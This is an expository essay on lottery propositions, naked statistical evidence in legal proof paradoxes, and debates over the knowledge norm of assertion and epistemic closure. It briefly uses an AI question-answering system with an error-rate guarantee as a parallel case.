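# Lottery propositions, naked statistical evidence and assertions backed by error-rate guarantees

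## The cases and terms needed to compare them

Statistics about a group often make a claim about one member very probable. Philosophers and legal theorists have long asked whether such statistics also let anyone know the claim or state it as a fact. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, discuss this problem mainly through lotteries. Legal theorists call it the proof paradox and discuss it through lawsuits in which the only evidence on some essential point is a statistic. The same problem now arises in computing, with AI systems that answer only when a statistical method limits how often they will be wrong. One case from each field shows the form the problem takes in all three.

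A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner. The organisers have made the draw but have not announced the result. Ana holds one ticket, and her only evidence about whether it won is the odds. The probability that it lost is 999,999 in a million.

In the Blue Bus case, which the legal scholar Laurence Tribe introduced in 1971, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind and the only witness. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest, so it is 80% likely that a Blue Bus hit her. The share varies between versions (Ross uses 75% in *Recent work on the proof paradox*). The story is loosely based on a 1945 Massachusetts case.

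Suppose a question-answering system declines some questions and answers the others. Its developers have certified that at most 1% of its answers are wrong. This is an error-rate guarantee, which is a mathematical bound, under stated assumptions, on how often a procedure errs over a population of cases. Statisticians typically derive such bounds from the procedure's record on past questions with known answers. A user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the system answers "1931". If the user treats this answer as a random draw from all the system's answers, the probability that the bridge opened in 1931 is at least 99%.

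In all three cases the high probability comes from a population (the tickets, the town's buses, the system's answers), and someone applies it to a single member. The probability would be the same even if that member were an exception. Ana's ticket had the same odds as the winning ticket. Blue Bus would still own 80% of the buses if a red one had hit Mrs Brown, and the developers' certificate would still be valid if the bridge had opened in 1932.

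### Naked statistical evidence and individualised evidence

Ana and Mrs Brown have what lawyers call naked statistical evidence, which gives only the frequency of a property in a group to which the case belongs. Lawyers contrast it with individualised evidence, such as an eyewitness report, which is supposed to bear on the particular case. The contrast is intuitive but hard to define.

The best-known attempt at a definition is in Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), which uses a case similar to Blue Bus. A weaving taxi forced Mrs Smith off the road at night. She could see that it was a cab but not what colour it was, and Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town that night. Thomson suspected that people find this evidence inadequate because it lacks an appropriate causal connection to the fact at issue. The fact may explain the evidence. If a witness says that the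 cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. The evidence may also help to explain the fact. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening which ended in a drunken brawl, the party would help to explain why a red cab caused the accident. Or the two may share a cause, as when a red cab with a plainly drunk driver crashes into a parked car four blocks further on. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has none of these connections with the accident.

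On this proposal, evidence is individualised only relative to a claim. Mrs Smith's testimony is individualised evidence that a cab caused the accident, because the vehicle's being a cab would explain why she thinks it was one, but it is not individualised evidence that the cab was red. Statistical evidence can also be individualised, in which case it is not naked. In Thomson's example, a job applicant alleges racial discrimination and shows that the employer's workforce differs sharply in composition from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the lopsided workforce and the applicant's rejection.

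Critics doubt that individualised evidence can be distinguished from statistical evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, several legal scholars have argued that all evidence works by putting a person in a class with others, such as people with certain facial features. On this view, an eyewitness report is one of many made in similar conditions, some fraction of which are correct. That is true, but it does not remove the causal difference that Thomson pointed to. It is harder to explain why that difference should matter. Thomson granted that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a good statistic, so the value of individualised evidence cannot lie in a higher probability. She called the question of where it does lie a very hard one.

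The certified answer may involve both kinds of evidence. The guarantee alone is naked statistical evidence, because it gives a frequency of correct answers in a group that includes this one. But if the system answered "1931" because its training data included accurate accounts of the bridge's opening, then the opening date helps to explain the answer, and by Thomson's test the answer itself could be individualised evidence. A user who knows only the guarantee cannot tell whether the system produced the answer in this way.

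### Gatecrasher and Prisoners

Two further stories recur in the legal literature. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised the first, Gatecrasher, which he set out in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). 1,000 people are in the seats at a rodeo, and only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a given spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. Civil courts require only that a claim be more probable than not, so the organisers should apparently win a case against A. Cohen thought that manifestly unjust. He added that if they could win against A, they could win against everyone in A's position, and so might collect 1,000 admission fees when 499 people had already paid. He concluded that legal proof is not based on mathematical probability.

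The stakes are higher in Prisoners, which concerns a criminal conviction. The case originates in Nesson's (1979) *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, an article on letting juries infer one element of a crime from proof of an associated fact. In the now-standard version, 99 of the 100 prisoners exercising in a yard attack and kill the only guard. The other prisoner takes no part, and no further information exists. The probability that a randomly picked prisoner is guilty is 0.99. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which has no official numerical threshold. Thomson cites a survey that asked judges to put a figure on this standard. Over two thirds chose 0.95 or less, and almost a third chose 1. By the majority's figures, the prisoner is guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, but most people who consider the case think a court should not convict him.

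The cases differ in what happens when someone draws the same conclusion about every member of the group.

| Case | Conclusion about one member | Probability | Errors if repeated for every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | This ticket lost | 0.999999 | Exactly 1 |
| Blue Bus | A Blue Bus hit Mrs Brown | 0.80 | Does not apply: there was one accident |
| Gatecrasher | This spectator did not pay | 0.501 | Exactly 499 |
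| Prisoners | This prisoner joined the attack | 0.99 | Exactly 1 |
| Certified system | This answer is correct | At least 0.99 | At most about 1%, possibly none |

In Gatecrasher and Prisoners, as in the lottery but not in Blue Bus, a policy of following the odds is therefore certain to go wrong somewhere. Part of the unease about the first two cases may come from that certainty rather than from the nature of the evidence. With the certified system, errors are permitted but not certain.

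Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, separates Blue Bus from the other two on different grounds. He argues that courts start with a particular act and ask whether this person did it, rather than starting with a person and asking whether he did something unlawful. There were 501 separate fraudulent entries at the rodeo, and the probability that A committed any specified one of them is 1 in 1,000. If a prosecutor charges a prisoner with inflicting the single knife wound in the guard's chest, the probability is 1 in 100. At probabilities this low, there is no paradox. The objection does not apply to Blue Bus, because one bus caused one accident and only its owner is in doubt.

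Schauer's objection is about legal procedure, and even there it does not apply to every criminal example. In one of Thomson's, two men, Tice and Simonson, independently fire shotguns at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The act is very specific and the probability that the pellet came from Tice's gun is 0.95, yet Thomson expected her readers to be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder. The objection has even less force outside the courtroom, because "A did not pay" is a definite claim, and one can ask whether anybody knows it without deciding what the organisers would have to plead.

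### Knowledge, closure and assertion

Nobody can know something false. If Ana's ticket won, she did not know that it lost, however good the odds were, and the same goes for a court that blames Blue Bus when a red bus was responsible. The puzzle is about the ordinary outcome, in which the belief is true. Suppose Ana's ticket did lose, and the odds had led her to believe so before the announcement. She was right, and her evidence made an error extremely unlikely, but most philosophers say she did not know that her ticket had lost until she heard the result.

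A lottery proposition is a claim that is very probable on the odds but apparently not known on that basis. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, uses the term only for claims that a given ticket is a loser. The wider use includes "this prisoner joined the attack". It leaves open whether "the bridge opened in 1931" is also a lottery proposition when a user has only the error-rate guarantee to rely on.

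The problem with lottery propositions cannot be low probability, because people often claim to know less probable things. Dana Nelkin, in her chapter of the volume that Douven edited, gives the example of a reader who learns from the news that a vote on Theresa May's Brexit plan was postponed. Newspapers make mistakes and readers misread, surely more often than once in a million. Yet the reader's belief seems better founded than Ana's. Nelkin's explanation is that Ana has only the odds to support her belief, whereas the reader has reports of the event.

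Two principles connect these judgments to the rest of what people know and say. One is closure, the principle that someone who knows a claim and competently deduces another from it also knows the second. If Ana reads that ticket 417,203 won and sees that hers has a different number, she can deduce, and thereby know, that hers lost. Closure also implies that anyone who denies that Ana knows her ticket lost must deny that she knows anything from which she could easily deduce it.

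The other principle is the knowledge norm of assertion, the rule that one should assert something only if one knows it. If Ana does not know that her ticket lost, she breaks the rule by saying "my ticket lost", even if it did. She may still say "my ticket almost certainly lost", because the odds are enough for her to know this weaker claim. Ross notes that courts cannot hedge like this. A private person who sees only statistics can settle for believing that someone is probably guilty, but a court has to treat the defendant as guilty or absolve him. A question-answering system could in principle return "1931" alone or with the error rate, and the knowledge norm sets different requirements for the two answers.

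### Kyburg's paradox is a different problem

The most famous lottery puzzle in philosophy is not about knowledge. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg published it in 1961, and it concerns rational acceptance, or what a person may reasonably believe outright. It sets three principles against one another, which Douven states in their modern form:

- The Lockean Thesis: it is rational to believe a claim outright if, and only if, it is rational to believe it to a degree above some threshold close to 1 but short of it.
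- The Conjunction Principle: if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe both together as a single claim.
- The No Contradictions Principle: it is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction.

If the threshold is 0.99, the Lockean Thesis makes it rational to believe that ticket 1 in Ana's lottery lost, because the probability that it lost is 0.999999. The same holds for every other ticket. By repeated use of the Conjunction Principle, it is then rational to believe that all million tickets lost. But the rules ensure that one ticket won, so it is also rational to believe that not all of them lost. Conjoining these two beliefs gives a contradiction, which the third principle forbids.

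The probability that tickets 1 to *k* all lost is 1 − *k*/1,000,000, which falls to 0.99 when *k* is 10,000 and to zero when *k* is a million. A believer who follows the Lockean Thesis has to stop adding tickets once this probability is too low for belief, while one who follows the Conjunction Principle has to keep adding them. Kyburg rejected the Conjunction Principle. Douven reports that most philosophers later thought this gave up too much and looked instead for a replacement for the Lockean Thesis, that very few have been willing to tolerate contradictions, and that no consensus is near.

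We can ask whether Ana knows without settling that dispute. Nelkin states a separate version of the paradox for knowledge. If Jim knows that his ticket will lose, then he knows the same about every other ticket, since his evidence about each is the same. He also knows that some ticket will win. These claims cannot all be true, so he cannot know them all, because knowledge requires truth. This argument doesn't need a conjunction principle. The usual response is to deny that Jim knows his ticket will lose. Many who accept this response still think it is rational for him to believe that his ticket will lose.

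The parity step is less secure than it looks. Jim has the same evidence about every ticket, but one of them will win. Someone who held that truth and a high enough probability together make knowledge could say that Jim knows of each of the 999,999 losing tickets that it will lose, and has a false belief only about the winner. That position is consistent, so the paradox does not refute it. An argument against it has to explain why "I know that my ticket lost" seems wrong even when the speaker's ticket did lose.

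## The argument from lottery tickets to a knowledge norm of assertion

Before the organisers announce the result, Ben tells his friend Ana, "Your ticket did not win." He is right, but his only evidence is the odds. Most philosophers who discuss such cases think he should not have said it. Timothy Williamson's explanation, the best known, is that Ben broke the knowledge norm of assertion because he did not know that the ticket had lost. Williamson defended this norm in "Knowing and Asserting" (1996), and his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) contains the version of the lottery argument that other philosophers usually quote.

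### Williamson's argument

McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, reconstructs the argument in detail. Applied to Ben and Ana, it runs as follows:

1. Ben's assertion is improper although it is true. Ana could fairly resent it once she learned that he had only the odds, and "But you don't know that!" would be a decisive criticism. It would be no criticism at all if Ben had said that her ticket was very likely to have lost.
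2. Better odds do not help. The organisers could sell ten billion tickets instead of a million, and Ben would still be wrong to say flatly that Ana's had lost.
3. A norm that requires only truth cannot explain this, because what Ben said is true. Nor can a norm that requires a probability of at least *t*, for any *t* below 1. In a lottery with *n* tickets and one winner, the probability that Ana's lost is 1 − 1/*n*, which reaches *t* once *n* is at least 1/(1 − *t*). If *t* is 0.9999, then 10,000 tickets are enough.
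4. Ben does not know that the ticket lost, and extra tickets would not change that either.
5. If people should assert only what they know, Ben's ignorance explains both why his assertion is improper and why the size of the lottery makes no difference.

Williamson compares what the speaker does to cheating, because the speaker claims an authority he lacks. Williamson allows one exception, for a person who says "Come off it, your ticket didn't win" in a joking tone, but he thinks the tone shows that this is not a flat assertion.

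The last step is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the alternative explanations are. One alternative is that Ben has the same grounds for saying of each ticket that it lost, and if he said it of all of them, he would say something false. Williamson offers an analogy that counts against this explanation. Someone with a large pile of chocolates, one of them contaminated, can reasonably eat one, even though there is a similar reason for eating each of the others and it would be foolish to eat them all. Similarly, the fact that Ben should not say of every ticket that it lost does not show that he should not say it of one.

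The argument can also look circular, because some philosophers reason in the opposite direction, from the knowledge norm and the impropriety of Ben's remark to the conclusion that he does not know. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, suggest a charitable reading on which Williamson and John Hawthorne offer a single explanation with two parts: assertion requires knowledge, and speakers realise that they do not know lottery propositions. That is a legitimate way to argue, but it means that the lottery cases support the two parts together and give anyone who rejects one part little reason to accept the other.

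### DeRose's newspaper comparison

DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, imagines a lottery with 20 million tickets. Someone with one ticket can say "It's probably a loser", or even "It's all but certain that it's a loser", but not "It's a loser". DeRose's working hypothesis is that people who flatly assert something represent themselves as knowing it, and the ticket holder does not seem to know that the ticket is a loser.

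He then compares the ticket with a basketball score. A morning newspaper reports that the Bulls beat the Knicks 95–83. As with Nelkin's news report, an error is more likely than a lottery win. DeRose's newspaper has several times swapped the winner and loser. Yet a reader who is asked whether the Bulls won can simply say, "Yes, they did."

This comparison closes a gap in Williamson's argument. Someone could propose that assertion requires a probability of exactly 1, which would rule out Ben's remark. But it would apparently rule out reporting the score as well. (Williamson holds that whatever a person knows has probability 1 on that person's evidence. On his view the score can therefore meet the requirement, but only because the reader knows it.)

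DeRose also tests some simpler explanations of the difference:

- **There has to be a winner.** A billionaire gives tickets to a million people and draws a number from 100 million, so there is a 99% chance that nobody wins. A ticket holder still cannot say "I lost" before hearing the number.
- **A large prize is at stake.** One copy of the Houston phone book has a single letter "f" printed in different ink, and nobody cares which copy it is. An owner still does not seem to know that it is some other copy.
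- **The speaker is thinking about probabilities.** A friend reminds a newspaper reader that papers make mistakes and that his grounds are probabilistic, and then asks whether the Bulls won. "Yes, they won" is still a good answer.

DeRose's own explanation is that the belief that the ticket lost lacks sensitivity, meaning that its holder would have believed this even if the ticket had won.

Three utterances help compare the knowledge norm with its rivals. In the *flat assertion*, Ben tells Ana "Your ticket did not win" on the odds alone, without mentioning his grounds. In the *open-odds assertion*, he says it just after they have agreed that neither has any information beyond the odds. In the *newspaper assertion*, he says it after reading the winning number in the paper and comparing it with her ticket. The knowledge norm forbids the flat and open-odds assertions but permits the newspaper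 assertion if the paper is right. DeRose's judgments agree. He thinks that two people who have just called the chance of winning too low to be worth considering still cannot say that they have lost.

### Whether the assertion is only misleading

Weiner (2005) argues in *Must we know what we say?* that assertions need only be true, and that general rules of conversation explain the rest. In his main example, which McKinnon discusses, a naval captain who has watched French ships manoeuvre all day tells his lieutenant that the French will wait until night to attack. The captain does not know this, but if the French do attack at night, the lieutenant seems to have no complaint.

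Ben's remark is also true, and he has excellent reason to think so. Weiner explains what is wrong with it using H. P. Grice's theory of conversation, on which hearers assume that a speaker is trying to be informative and has adequate evidence. Ana already knows the odds, so Ben would be telling her nothing useful unless he had heard something about the draw. She therefore infers that he has, and his true remark has misled her by what it suggested.

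The newspaper assertion is proper on this account because Ben has news. The open-odds assertion gives Ana nothing to infer, and Ben's remark is merely pointless unless she needs reminding of how unlikely a win is. That exception is attractive because it covers an exchange that Hill and Schechter find entirely natural. Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wants to allow for his lottery ticket winning. Jerry tells him to get serious, because they both know he is not going to win.

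Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, objects that "You lost" is improper even when the hearer doesn't know the odds. If someone explaining lotteries said it to a novice who had no idea what would happen to her ticket, it would be informative even if the speaker had no inside information, but it still seems wrong. He adds that giving the reason doesn't help, as in "Your ticket lost because there are so many tickets that a win is exceedingly unlikely." This is a serious problem for Weiner, because a speaker who has disclosed his grounds leaves the hearer no room for a mistaken inference about them, so the fault must lie in the assertion itself.

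Hill and Schechter also appeal to Grice, but their explanation does not depend on inside information. They propose that speakers should assert only what they justifiably believe, and that asserting something implies that it is more relevant to the hearer's needs than anything else the speaker justifiably believes. Suppose Mary is deciding whether to sell her ticket for a penny. She needs to hear that it has a small chance of winning, so Carol would mislead her by saying that it will lose. Dan can ignore his own small chance of winning when he plans his budget, so Jerry may say that Dan will not win. On this account, the flat and open-odds assertions are either both proper or both improper, depending on what Ana has to decide. Hill and Schechter are also tempted to say that people can know that a ticket will lose. If they can, a lack of knowledge could not be what is wrong with Carol's remark.

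DeRose's phone book is an awkward case for them. Nobody has a decision to make about the ink, so the small chance of having the odd copy is no more relevant than the plain claim. Yet "My copy isn't the odd one" still sounds unfounded, and they would have to treat that reaction as a mistake.

Hill and Schechter's other argument against the knowledge norm is about simplicity. In an example of McKinnon's, a memo gives the time of a meeting as 3:30, and a colleague passes this on without knowing that the organiser has just moved the meeting to 4:00. People do not usually criticise such a speaker. Williamson says that she broke the rule but has an excuse, since she reasonably thought she knew. Hill and Schechter reply that a rule requiring justified belief does not need such excuses. They have a point, but their rule needs the relevance principle to deal with lotteries, so it simplifies less than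 it first appears to.

### Whether the speaker lacks the right kind of reason

Another response accepts that Ben's grounds are inadequate but denies that assertion requires knowledge. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, Kvanvig requires justification instead. It must be the kind of justification that would put the speaker in a position to know, though it may fail to do so because the claim is false. A newspaper report provides this kind of justification, but the odds do not, however long they are. Kvanvig's account therefore agrees with the knowledge norm on all three utterances. The two differ only if the newspaper has misprinted the number, in which case Ben's assertion would be proper for Kvanvig but an excusable breach for Williamson.

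Willard-Kyle finds this unstable. If knowledge did not matter to assertion, it would be hard to see why assertion should require the kind of justification that leads to knowledge. That is a good reason to think knowledge is part of the explanation, but it does not show that every proper assertion has to express knowledge.

Willard-Kyle's own norm also stops short of that. He thinks a speaker must be in a position to know what she says, whether or not she believes it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a paediatrician has excellent evidence that vaccines do not cause autism, but grief over his daughter's diagnosis has made him stop believing it. So when he tells parents that there is no connection, he does not know it. Willard-Kyle thinks the assertion is still proper, because the doctor lacks only the belief. Ben, by contrast, could not come to know that Ana's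 ticket lost without new evidence, whatever he believed.

McKinnon (2013), in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Irrelevant Alternatives*, develops the Non-Destabilizing Alternatives Theory. Like related theories, it holds that people can know or assert something that is less than certain if they can properly ignore the remaining possibilities. Someone who says "My car is in the driveway" can ignore the possibility that it was stolen, but Ben cannot ignore the possibility that Ana's ticket won, so his reasons are inadequate for both knowing and asserting that it lost. McKinnon concludes that the lottery cases no longer favour the knowledge norm over a norm requiring good reasons.

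This gives the same results as Kvanvig's account on the three utterances, provided that Ben can ignore the possibility of a misprint. Any theory in the family has to explain why he can. In Stewart Cohen's earlier version, statistical reasons make the chance of error salient, which makes people unwilling to attribute knowledge. DeRose replied that "Yes, they won" is still a good answer in the conversation where the friend dwells on newspaper errors. A successful theory therefore needs a test for which possibilities can be ignored, and the test cannot simply be whether anyone has mentioned the possibility or whether the speaker knows that it is false.

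### Whether the hearer's needs set the standard

Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, holds that a speaker's main duty is to help the person addressed. In his example, Sheila and Aaron have split a muffin. She is allergic to nuts, and he merely dislikes them. Her evidence that the muffin is nut-free is too weak for her to believe it, since a mistake could put her in hospital, but it is good enough for him. Subway doors are closing, so she has no time to explain. Hinchman thinks she may tell Aaron flatly that the muffin has no nuts, though she neither knows nor believes this.

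The problem with Ben's remark, on this view, is that Ana cannot come to know from it that her ticket lost. The standard can vary with her situation, but the odds alone never meet it. Hinchman imagines a man who is about to lose his house and must decide within the hour whether to put his furniture on a neighbour's van or hope for a lottery win. Sally, who works at a television station, has overheard someone apparently in authority call the winner "she". This is weak evidence, but Hinchman thinks it may entitle her to tell the man that his ticket lost. A speaker with only the odds would not be entitled to say this, even to someone in the same trouble.

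A person alone in a room who says "My ticket has lost!" because of the odds also seems to be at fault, although there is no hearer to fail. Hinchman answers that judgment requires knowledge, or strictly a conclusive warrant. To judge that the ticket lost is to treat the question as closed, and someone who plainly cannot inform anybody of the answer is confused if he does that. The flat and open-odds assertions are therefore both improper. The newspaper assertion is proper if the report is good enough for Ana's purposes, which it might not be if she were about to throw the ticket away.

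A defender of the knowledge norm can say that Sheila breaks it for a good reason. Hinchman answers that Aaron could fairly complain if she kept quiet. Aaron could complain, but perhaps only because silence would be unhelpful. Willard-Kyle's objection to other norms based on what the hearer can learn also seems to apply here. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, could properly tell Inspector Javert, "You'll never believe that I've changed even though I have!" Javert could never know this, because he would have to believe that Valjean had changed.

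### Whether the assertion is proper after all

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) reject the assumption that assertion on the odds is generally improper, arguing that people often properly assert what they neither know nor are sure of. In one of their examples, Miriam has one of 2,000 lottery tickets and says she is not saving for retirement because she has entered the lottery. Lucy replies, "That's nuts. You're not going to win the lottery!" In another, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Asked who she thinks will win, Jill answers that Claire will, although the probability is only one in four. In a third, a game-show contestant has just admitted not knowing when the Seven Years' War began. When the host makes him guess, he may still say, "The war started in 1760."

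Mandelkern and Dorst propose that speakers should say the strongest thing they believe about the question under discussion. They treat belief as a compromise between being accurate and being informative, and the balance shifts from one conversation to another. A witness under oath should be more cautious than a friend discussing an election. On this view, Ben's flat assertion is improper only where the standard is high, and his open-odds assertion will often be fine. They give little weight to the retort "You don't know that!", because people can use it against almost any assertion, including one about where someone parked a car.

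An obvious reply is that these speakers are predicting or guessing, not asserting in Williamson's sense. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that it is circular to define assertion as the kind of statement that has to meet a strict norm and then conclude that assertion has a strict norm. They ask for an independent way to tell assertions from predictions and guesses. Tone might provide one for Lucy, whose "That's nuts" does sound like the joking tone Williamson set aside, but it would not cover Jill or the contestant.

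DeRose's comparison is a harder problem for them. "Your ticket lost" is more probable than "The Bulls won", and each fully answers the question that prompted it. A standard low enough to permit the claim about the Bulls should therefore permit the claim about the ticket. But if someone asked about both in the same conversation, the two answers would not sound equally good, and standards that vary between conversations do not explain that difference.

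### What the argument supports if several explanations fit

| Account | Flat assertion | Open-odds assertion | Newspaper assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm | Improper | Improper | Proper if the paper is right |
| Weiner | Improper: suggests inside information | Pointless, unless Ana needs reminding | Proper if the paper is right |
| Hill and Schechter | Improper if the small chance matters to Ana's decision | Same as the flat assertion | Proper |
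| Kvanvig | Improper | Improper | Proper even if the paper is wrong |
| McKinnon | Improper | Improper | Proper if Ben can ignore misprints |
| Hinchman | Improper | Improper | Proper if the report meets Ana's needs |
| Mandelkern and Dorst | Depends on the conversation | Often proper | Proper |

These accounts disagree most clearly about the open-odds assertion, but philosophers' judgments about it also conflict. DeRose finds it improper, while Hill and Schechter and Mandelkern and Dorst give examples in which it seems fine. In their examples, unlike his, the draw is still to come and the hearer is in danger of relying on a win, so "You're not going to win" may be a way of saying "Don't count on it." Ana's case is closer to DeRose's, because Ben is talking about a draw that has already happened and she wants to know the result. DeRose's judgment seems the better one there.

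If DeRose is right about these cases, the lottery argument seriously weakens the case for norms that require only truth or high probability. Weiner's additions to the truth norm do not save it, because they do not explain the case of the novice. But the argument does not show that the norm is knowledge. Kvanvig, McKinnon, Hinchman and Willard-Kyle all agree with Williamson that Ben should not have spoken. Ben might be at fault because assertion requires knowledge, or because knowledge and assertion both require something that the odds cannot supply. The lottery cases fit either explanation, since the speaker lacks both knowledge and that further thing.

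To choose between these explanations, we need cases where they make different predictions, such as the misprinted result or the grieving doctor. Williamson also has an independent argument for the knowledge norm from sentences like "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining", which sound absurd and which nobody could know to be true. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds just as bad, yet nobody thinks that people should assert only what they would bet their lives on. That reply weakens the argument, although the two sentences could sound absurd for different reasons.

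## How doubt about lottery tickets spreads to ordinary knowledge

In *Knowledge and Lotteries*, Hawthorne (2004) points out that people who deny that Ana knows her ticket lost still credit her with knowing ordinary things that could not be true if it had won. So the denial matters more than it seems to, even though she will soon hear the result.

Suppose that Ana has a modest salary and almost no savings, and that the prize is several million pounds. She tells Ben that she won't be able to afford a yacht this year, and he would naturally say that she knows this. If her ticket had won, however, she could afford one. Baumann (2020), in *DeRose on Lotteries*, sets out a puzzle of this kind as three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

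- Ana knows that she will not be able to afford a yacht this year.
- Ana does not know that her ticket lost.
- If Ana does not know that her ticket lost, she does not know that she will be unable to afford a yacht this year.

The third claim rests on closure. Ana knows how large the prize is, so she can deduce from the claim about the yacht that her ticket lost. If she knew the claim about the yacht and still knows it when she finishes the deduction, closure implies that she has learned that her ticket lost just by making the deduction.

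### Parked cars and other unofficial lotteries

The puzzle also arises without a real lottery. Vogel (1990), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, describes a driver who parked on Avenue A, in a large American city, a few hours ago and remembers exactly where. Most people would say the driver knows where the car is. If it is on Avenue A, nobody has stolen it and driven it away. But thieves take hundreds of cars in such cities every day, and many people hesitate to say the driver knows that this car is not one of them.

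This case is simpler than the yacht case because the deduction needs no extra premise about a prize. It also confirms that low probability doesn't explain why people hesitate to attribute knowledge. A claim is never more probable than something it entails, so "nobody has driven my car away" is at least as probable as "my car is on Avenue A". Yet people are more willing to say that the driver knows the car is on Avenue A than that the driver knows nobody has driven it away.

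Vogel compares parking in such an area to entering a lottery in which thieves draw the winners. It would not be abnormal for them to pick this car, and the theft figures give the driver a small reason to think they have. It would also be arbitrary to believe that this car is safe without believing the same of similar cars nearby. Not every remote possibility has these features. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a zoo visitor sees a zebra. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. Vogel thinks the visitor does know that it is not a painted mule, because zoos don't normally do such things and there is no known rate at which apparent zebras turn out to be painted mules.

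Many other cases resemble lotteries. Someone may know who the president is but apparently not know that he hasn't had a fatal heart attack in the last five minutes. They may also know that the Golden Gate Bridge spans the mouth of San Francisco Bay, but apparently not that a meteorite hasn't just demolished it. If closure holds and people really don't know these entailed claims, they know very little about the present state of the world beyond their immediate surroundings. Vogel calls this result "semi-skepticism".

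### Parity reasoning

Hawthorne thinks people typically deny knowing lottery propositions because of what he calls parity reasoning. They see the possibility in question as one of a set, and they have no appreciably stronger reason to rule it out than to rule out any of the others. It would be absurd to claim to know of each one that it will not happen, so they conclude that they do not know this about the one in question.

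Hill and Schechter illustrate his argument with a 1,000-ticket lottery in which ticket 1,000 will win. I hold ticket 1, and my friends hold tickets 2 to 999. If I can know from the odds that my ticket will lose, I can know the same about each of my friends' tickets. I can then combine this knowledge to know that all 999 tickets will lose, and therefore that ticket 1,000 will win. But nobody can work out the winner of a fair lottery this way.

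Nelkin's paradox concerned someone who claimed to know of every ticket that it would lose, and one of those claims had to be false. Here all 999 beliefs are true, so the argument is also a problem for anyone who holds that people can know of each losing ticket, but not of the winner, that it will lose. The argument requires multi-premise closure, which is a stronger principle than the yacht puzzle needs. Under multi-premise closure, someone who knows several claims and competently deduces another from all of them together knows that claim too.

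Hill and Schechter reject this principle because small risks add up, as they do in Kyburg's paradox. In their lottery, each of the 999 claims has a probability of 0.999, but the probability that all of them are true is 0.001. They add that a person who joined together everything she knew would be arrogant to believe the result, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes. Baumann also objects that to reach the conclusion about ticket 1,000, I have to leave that ticket out when I combine my beliefs, and I have no reason to leave out that one rather than any other.

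These objections are convincing if people can know things that are less than certain on their evidence, which Williamson would deny. But they do not solve the puzzle about the car. The driver deduces "nobody has driven my car away" from a single premise, so no risks add up, and Hill and Schechter accept that their examples do not count against closure for single premises. Their objections weaken one argument against saying that people know lottery propositions.

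### The ways out and what they cost

A sceptic keeps closure and denies that Ana knows she can't afford a yacht. The review of Hawthorne's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why this view creates serious problems for Hawthorne. He accepts the knowledge norm of assertion and a similar rule for decisions, that people should rely only on what they know. If they know almost nothing, almost everything they say and do is improper. Scepticism would also undermine the lottery argument for the knowledge norm, which depends on a contrast between Ben's remark based on the odds and his remark based on the newspaper. For a sceptic, neither remark expresses knowledge.

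The opposite response is that Ana does know that her ticket lost. Reed, in *Fallibilism and the Lottery paradox*, observes that such a belief seems as well justified as standard examples of knowledge. Baumann defends the response with a series of cases. He starts with a million tickets and one winner, then swaps the prizes so that only one ticket loses. Next the loser is shot, then the player fires a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet, and finally a patient takes a drug that kills one user in a million. Baumann finds it very plausible that a patient who suffers no ill effects knew that she would survive. None of the changes from one case to the next seems relevant to knowledge, so he concludes that the holder of a losing ticket can know that it will lose.

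The series shows that the two cases must be judged alike, but someone who is surer that Ana doesn't know her ticket will lose can reason in the other direction and conclude that the patient knew only that she would almost certainly survive. Another problem is that if Ana knows her ticket is worthless, it seems she should sell it for a penny before the announcement, which would be foolish. Hill and Schechter reply that knowing something does not always entitle people to rely on it in decisions. That may be right about tickets, but it weakens the connection between knowledge and action that made knowledge seem worth having.

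Dretske denies closure. He thinks the zoo visitor knows that the animal is a zebra but not that it isn't a painted mule, and one could say the same about the yacht and the ticket. The obvious objection is that he must then accept odd-sounding remarks like "I know my car is on Avenue A, but I don't know that nobody has driven it away." Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, replies that such claims sound better when they are about other people. Suppose a couple read in a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While his wife fetches coffee, the husband asks a ticket agent whether the times have changed and learns that they have not. He could naturally say that his wife knows when the train leaves, but he would not say that she knows the timetable is still right.

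A less obvious problem with rejecting closure is that the unwanted deduction can rely only on steps that seem beyond doubt. "My car is on Avenue A" is logically equivalent to "my car is on Avenue A and nobody has driven it away", and anyone who knows the second claim seems to know both parts of it. To block this deduction, a critic of closure has to deny either that knowledge extends to obvious logical equivalents or that people who know a conjunction know each part of it. Either denial is harder to believe than the claim that the driver knows nobody has taken the car.

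Contextualists try to keep closure and most ordinary knowledge by holding that the standard for "know" changes between conversations, much as the standard for "tall" does. On Stewart Cohen's version, it can be true to say in a relaxed conversation that Ana knows both about the yacht and about the ticket. When someone draws attention to the chance of winning, the standard rises and it becomes false to say that she knows about either. Closure seems to fail only because people compare a judgment made before the change with one made after it.

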